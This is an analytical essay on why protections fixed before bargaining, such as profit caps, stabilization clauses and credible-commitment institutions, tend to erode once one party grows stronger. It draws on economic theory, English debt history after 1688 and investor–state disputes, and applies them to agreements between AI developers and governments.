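Promises like the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's profit cap are easy to make early, but someone may want to drop them once they start to matter. The same is true of any floor (a limit on how badly a party can end up) that the parties fix before they bargain. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s that people who do not know their future position should want such a floor. Over about the same period, governments and oil companies have found that floors are hard to keep.

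### Choosing rules before knowing who will be stronger

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the case for fixing protections in advance in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagined people choosing the rules for a long series of later decisions. Nobody can predict which side they will be on in each decision, so a rule that favors one side is about as likely to hurt them as to help. Each person therefore has a selfish reason to choose rules that work well for an average participant. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to want the most protection, close to a personal veto, against decisions that could take away their property or basic rights.

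The philosopher John Rawls reached a similar conclusion from a moral starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents, religion or place in society. He argued that they would guarantee everyone basic liberties and an adequate minimum income, since any of them might turn out to be the poorest.

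Suppose two parties will divide 100, and each is equally likely to be the stronger. Without a floor on the weaker party's share, the stronger will get 90 and the weaker 10. With a floor, they will get 70 and 30. Each party values its share at the square root of the amount, so an increase from 10 to 30 matters more to it than an increase from 70 to 90. The floor is worth (√70 + √30)/2, or 6.92, to each party, and having no floor is worth (√90 + √10)/2, or 6.32, so both accept the floor. They would still accept it if courts and inspectors used up 16 of the 100, as long as the parties split the remaining 84 in the same proportions.

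| Chance of being the stronger | Value with the floor | Value without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.06 | 4.43 | Accepts |
| 50% | 6.92 | 6.32 | Accepts |
| 67.4% | 7.42 | 7.42 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 7.79 | 8.22 | Refuses |

The result depends on how much a party fears a bad outcome. At even odds, a party that values every unit equally expects 50 with or without the floor, so it gains nothing from the floor. Investors who hold shares in many companies come closer to this than a ministry that has one hospital system to run.

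Rawls thought people behind the veil would ignore the odds and follow a rule called maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. In the example, that is always the floor, because 30 is more than 10. He thought this rule made sense when people have little basis for estimating the odds, care relatively little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could end up in a position they could not accept under the alternatives. His opponents would treat unknown outcomes as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average, as in the even-odds calculation.

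A small state choosing an AI supplier for its hospitals comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's conditions, because losing the service would hurt it much more than a discount would help. The conditions fit a frontier developer badly, because its investors bought shares hoping for enormous profits.

### Parties that already know their position

Governments and AI developers are not behind a veil. In the example, a party with a chance *p* of being the stronger accepts the floor only if

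*p* × (√90 − √70) < (1 − *p*) × (√30 − √10),

which means that *p* must be below about 67 percent. The leading state in the earlier treaty example, with an 80 percent chance of winning the race, would refuse. A party with a 70 percent chance would refuse this floor too, but would just accept a weaker one that split the money 80 to 20. Above 75 percent, a party would refuse even the smallest floor. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal, because if both parties put their own chances at 70 percent, both will refuse a 70–30 floor, although they cannot both be right.

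Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged this limit, writing that on economic grounds alone, members of a dominant group that already holds power "would never rationally choose" rules that gave weaker people an equal part in government. Their argument is stronger when people move between groups.

An AI developer can be the weaker party in one negotiation and the stronger party in another, as Anthropic was in its dealings with the Pentagon and is in its dealings with Rwanda. A general rule against cutting off the other side without notice would have protected Anthropic with the Pentagon and would restrain it with Rwanda. A company that expects to be in both positions has more reason to accept such a rule than its strength in any single negotiation suggests.

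The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls's argument by pointing out that a hypothetical agreement does not bind anyone. Rawls's defenders reply that he meant the agreement as a way to work out what is fair, not as a source of new obligations. This is a reasonable defense, but it means that the veil of ignorance can show at most that a floor of protections is fair, which gives a developer that already leads the market no additional reason to keep one.

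### When one party grows stronger

Once both parties know which is stronger, the stronger one gains 20 by breaking the promise and taking 90 instead of 70. It signed because it feared ending up with 10, and it no longer has that fear. It will keep the promise only if breaking it would bring other losses of at least 20.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, listed this commitment problem as one reason rational states fight. In Powell's (2006) model, from *War as a Commitment Problem*, a deal fails when one side's power grows in a single period by more than the surplus the two sides get from not fighting. For example, if a war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake and both sides are patient, the declining state attacks when it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than about 11 percentage points.

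Smaller shifts in power need not lead to war, because the parties can adjust the terms a little at a time. A floor should therefore be easier to keep if power shifts gradually and the parties revise their agreement often. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state achieves it. A sudden jump in capability would leave little time for small adjustments.

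Another solution is to limit the growth in power itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) presents a model in which shifts in power never cause war if states can negotiate over what makes them powerful, for example by agreeing on a demilitarized zone. For AI, the equivalent might be a cap on each side's computing power. A cap could protect a weaker state better than a promised share of the benefits, because it also limits how much the stronger state could gain by breaking its word. But the stronger state must first agree to the cap, and it is free to refuse.

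Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, gives a more hopeful result. In his model, countries form and dissolve binding agreements, and an agreement that includes every country lasts once reached, even if any single member could end it, because a country that would gain by breaking it up would have done better not to sign. However, the model holds each country's benefits from a given arrangement constant over time, so it leaves out the case that concerns Fearon and Powell, in which a country grows stronger after signing.

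### Events nobody foresaw

Even parties that intend to keep an agreement may find that it does not cover what has happened. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore helped build the theory of incomplete contracts around this problem. No contract can describe every future event, so the parties will have to renegotiate at some point, and the outcome will depend heavily on who controls the important assets. If an AI developer controls the model and the computers when a gap in the contract appears, it can largely decide how to fill the gap.

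Maskin and Tirole (1999) said in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that economists had exaggerated how much unforeseen events limit contracts. They argued that parties who cannot describe future events can still write a good contract if they can estimate what they might gain or lose. Hart and Moore replied that this works only if the parties can commit not to renegotiate later.

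Maskin and Tirole's point is still useful for drafting. A contract can require the developer to keep a hospital's service running for 90 days or pay a fixed sum, whatever causes the model to stop working. The two sides then don't have to list or predict the possible causes. They only need to estimate how much harm an interruption would do.

Early rules can also be wrong. A fixed limit on training computation allows more capable models each year as training methods improve, although nobody has decided to loosen it. People who write the rules may also favor themselves, as the founders of Intelsat did when they settled its terms before most developing countries could take part.

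Letting every party veto changes would protect the weaker ones, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct. Buchanan and Tullock expected bargaining to become very difficult as the required level of agreement approached unanimity, because each person could hold out for most of the benefit. An AI agreement that needed every member's consent to change a technical limit could leave a bad limit in place for years.

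### The English crown after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, give the best-known account of how a strong party can make its promises believable. Their example is the English crown, which often treated its lenders badly. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10 percent. He paid the interest for that year but refused to repay the principal, and the lenders waited until 1628 to get it back.

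A ruler who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay, but North and Weingast think reputation fails to protect lenders when they most need it. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about his credit ten years later. Medieval rulers also tended to turn on their lenders when another source of money appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. A government with several AI suppliers can likewise treat one of them badly and still buy from the others.

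After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Parliament, which represented people with wealth, could also audit the crown's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Charles I and James II had both lost their thrones, so the threat of removal was credible. William III also benefited from keeping the bargain, because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France.

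Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent by the 1730s. North and Weingast interpret the rise in borrowing and the fall in rates together as evidence that lenders had come to trust the government.

Later researchers have disputed much of this. Sussman and Yafeh's response, which has the same main title, *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. British interest rates also moved with Dutch ones, so Parliament's new powers probably do not explain most of the later fall. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argued that giving several institutions a veto helps lenders only under some political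 conditions, depending on whose interests those institutions represent.

Cox's *Sovereign credibility and public revenue* reviews other objections before defending a revised version of the theory. Pincus and Robinson found no sharp break with the past in any of the specific reforms. Murphy concluded that faith in Parliament's ability to pay had fallen by 1696, and Hoppit concluded that property became less secure after the revolution.

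Cox replies that credibility belongs to each separate promise, not to a country, and that a promise is only as strong as the weakest legal limit on evading it. James I sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and the price fell to £220. The earlier buyers kept their titles, but the titles had lost most of their value. In Cox's view, 1688 mattered because Parliament simultaneously gained control of all the main ways to evade a promise. Anthropic lacked such complete protection, so it won under one procurement law but remained excluded under another.

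The critics have seriously weakened the claim that new institutions quickly made borrowing cheap. They have done less to weaken the narrower claim that a lender is safer when someone who would also lose from a default can block it. The narrower claim is the useful one for AI agreements. Stasavage's condition applies to it, so a legislature or court with a veto protects a developer, or the public, only if it is willing to use that veto.

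### The obsolescing bargain

Oil and mining companies have the longest record of bargaining with governments over large investments. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described their typical experience as an "obsolescing bargain". The government offers generous terms at first and asks for more once the company has built something that, like a data centre, it cannot move.

Suppose a mine costs 60 to build and then earns 100 after running costs. The company and the state agree that the company will get 75 and the state 25, which leaves the company a profit of 15. Once the mine is built, the company can't recover the 60. Suppose the state then reopens the deal, and neither side would earn anything from an idle mine. In Nash's model, two sides with equal bargaining power would split the 100 evenly, so the company would get 50 and lose 10 overall. A company that foresees this will not build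 the mine, and the state will get nothing instead of 25. The state would therefore be better off if it could bind itself in advance.

Companies have tried to solve this problem with stabilization clauses. In these clauses, as *Resource Nationalism in International Investment Law* explains, the state agrees not to take any legislative or administrative action that would harm the investor's rights. The strictest clauses freeze the law as it applies to the project. Milder ones let the state change the law but require it to compensate the company for the cost.

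The company also needs a judge the state doesn't control, and international arbitration is meant to provide one. A contract or an investment treaty lets the company bring its claim before a panel of arbitrators, and courts in many other countries will enforce the panel's decision against the state's assets. In disputes over oil nationalizations in Libya and Kuwait, tribunals rejected the argument that a state could freely break its contracts with foreign investors. By the end of 2014, investors had brought nearly 500 cases under investment treaties.

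### Occidental and Ecuador

In May 2006 Ecuador cancelled a contract with the American company Occidental and took over its oil field. Occidental had transferred part of its interest to another company without the government's approval. In October 2012 a tribunal agreed that Occidental was partly at fault but found the cancellation disproportionate, and awarded Occidental about $1.77 billion. In 2015 a review committee cut the award to about $1.06 billion because 40 percent of the investment belonged to the other company. Ecuador settled in 2016 for about $980 million.

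Ecuador therefore paid about 92 percent of the corrected award, excluding interest. This is a good result for a claim against a government that had already taken the asset. But Occidental waited almost ten years for the money, and Ecuador kept the oil field throughout. A large oil company with other fields can survive such a wait, but a young AI developer that has lost its customers or a hospital that has lost its software may not.

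*Protecting International Energy Investments*, by the law firm Pillsbury, advises energy companies to make a deal valuable enough that the host government wants to keep it, rather than focus mainly on protections that apply only after an investment has failed. William III's position after 1688 shows the advantage of this approach, since he needed the tax revenue that came with the new limits on his power.

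### The objection that investors' rights stop states from regulating

The same protections can cause harm when the state is the weaker party. A government may sign a contract for a mine or plantation and later find that the project pollutes a river or displaces farmers. *At the Intersection of Land Grievances and Legal Liability* (Cordes, Johnson and Szoke-Burke, 2017) describes governments that face claims from both investors and affected communities. *From Business Plans to International Rights* (Larkin) examines how international law has come to protect investors' business plans and what states can do to reassert their own law.

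Freezing the law could do similar harm in AI policy. Suppose a small state had promised a developer in 2025 that no new law would raise the cost of its data centre. After a breach like the one in Australia, the state might have to compensate the developer for requiring it to report such incidents.

Poor states may accept these terms even if they do not benefit from them. If a few sign investment treaties to attract companies, others may have to follow to avoid losing investment. Once all have signed, none has an advantage over the others, and all may be worse off than if none had signed. Smaller states competing for data centres could end up in the same position.

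Some governments have answered with pressure of their own. A 2017 Tanzanian law lets the government demand new terms in natural-resource contracts it considers unconscionable. If the two sides do not agree within 90 days or extend the talks, the disputed terms lapse. That year Tanzania also sent the gold producer Acacia a tax bill of about $190 billion. In 2019 Acacia's parent company, Barrick, settled for $300 million, a 16 percent stake in the mines for the state and an equal split of the economic benefits. The bill was so much larger than the settlement that it makes more sense as a threat than as a debt anyone expected to collect.

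Under many newer treaties, ordinary, non-discriminatory rules to protect health or the environment do not normally count as taking an investor's property. The United Nations' 2011 principles for responsible contracts advise against stabilization clauses that interfere with a state's genuine efforts to meet its human rights obligations. India, Indonesia and South Africa ended many of their old treaties, although such treaties often protect existing investments for ten years or more after termination. These reforms are meant to separate regulation from retaliation, which Nash's model does not do, but arbitrators still have to decide whether a particular measure is regulation or retaliation.

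*Resource Nationalism in International Investment Law* proposes replacing frozen terms with a duty to renegotiate in good faith when circumstances change. This would leave room for new laws, but the parties would not have to reach an agreement, so the side that benefits if talks fail can wait. Under Tanzania's law, the state benefits because the disputed terms lapse. The United States benefited under Intelsat's interim agreement because the old terms stayed in force.

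### When a floor has held

Protections fixed in advance are most likely to last if neither party controls the people who enforce them. English lenders were safer when the king could not dismiss judges, and Occidental could take its claim outside Ecuador's courts. Developers and small states can also use courts or arbitrators. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so a treaty between them would have to rely on each side's ability to punish the other, or on benefits that both would lose if it ended.

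The injured party must also be able to detect the breach. A lender knows on the due date whether the money has arrived, and an oil company knows when a government has taken its field. But a developer may never learn how an army uses a model on a classified network. In the example with 100 to divide, the stronger party gains 20 by breaking its promise. If it has an even chance of being caught, the penalty has to be 40 to deter it. Promises to pay money, give notice or keep a service running are therefore easier to protect than promises about secret conduct.

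Delay weakens the penalty further. If the stronger party discounts the future at 10 percent a year and would pay the penalty only after ten years, it has to rise from 40 to about 104 to have the same effect, which is more than the total the parties were dividing. A remedy has to arrive before the harm becomes permanent, as the emergency order in San Francisco largely did for Anthropic.

The parties can also set up part of the remedy in advance. In the 1690s Parliament set aside a specific tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so lenders did not depend on the king's decision each year. Similarly, a developer could deposit enough money with a third party to run a hospital's service for 90 days, and the hospital could draw on it as soon as the service stopped.

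Finally, a floor needs a set procedure for revision, because power and technology will change. Frequent reviews keep each adjustment small, and fixed dates prevent the stronger party from putting off talks indefinitely. The agreement also needs a rule for what happens if talks fail. An independent arbitrator could choose between the two sides' final offers, with the basic protections staying in force until the decision. This would prevent the stronger party from removing the floor, or the weaker party from keeping an obsolete rule, by refusing to agree.
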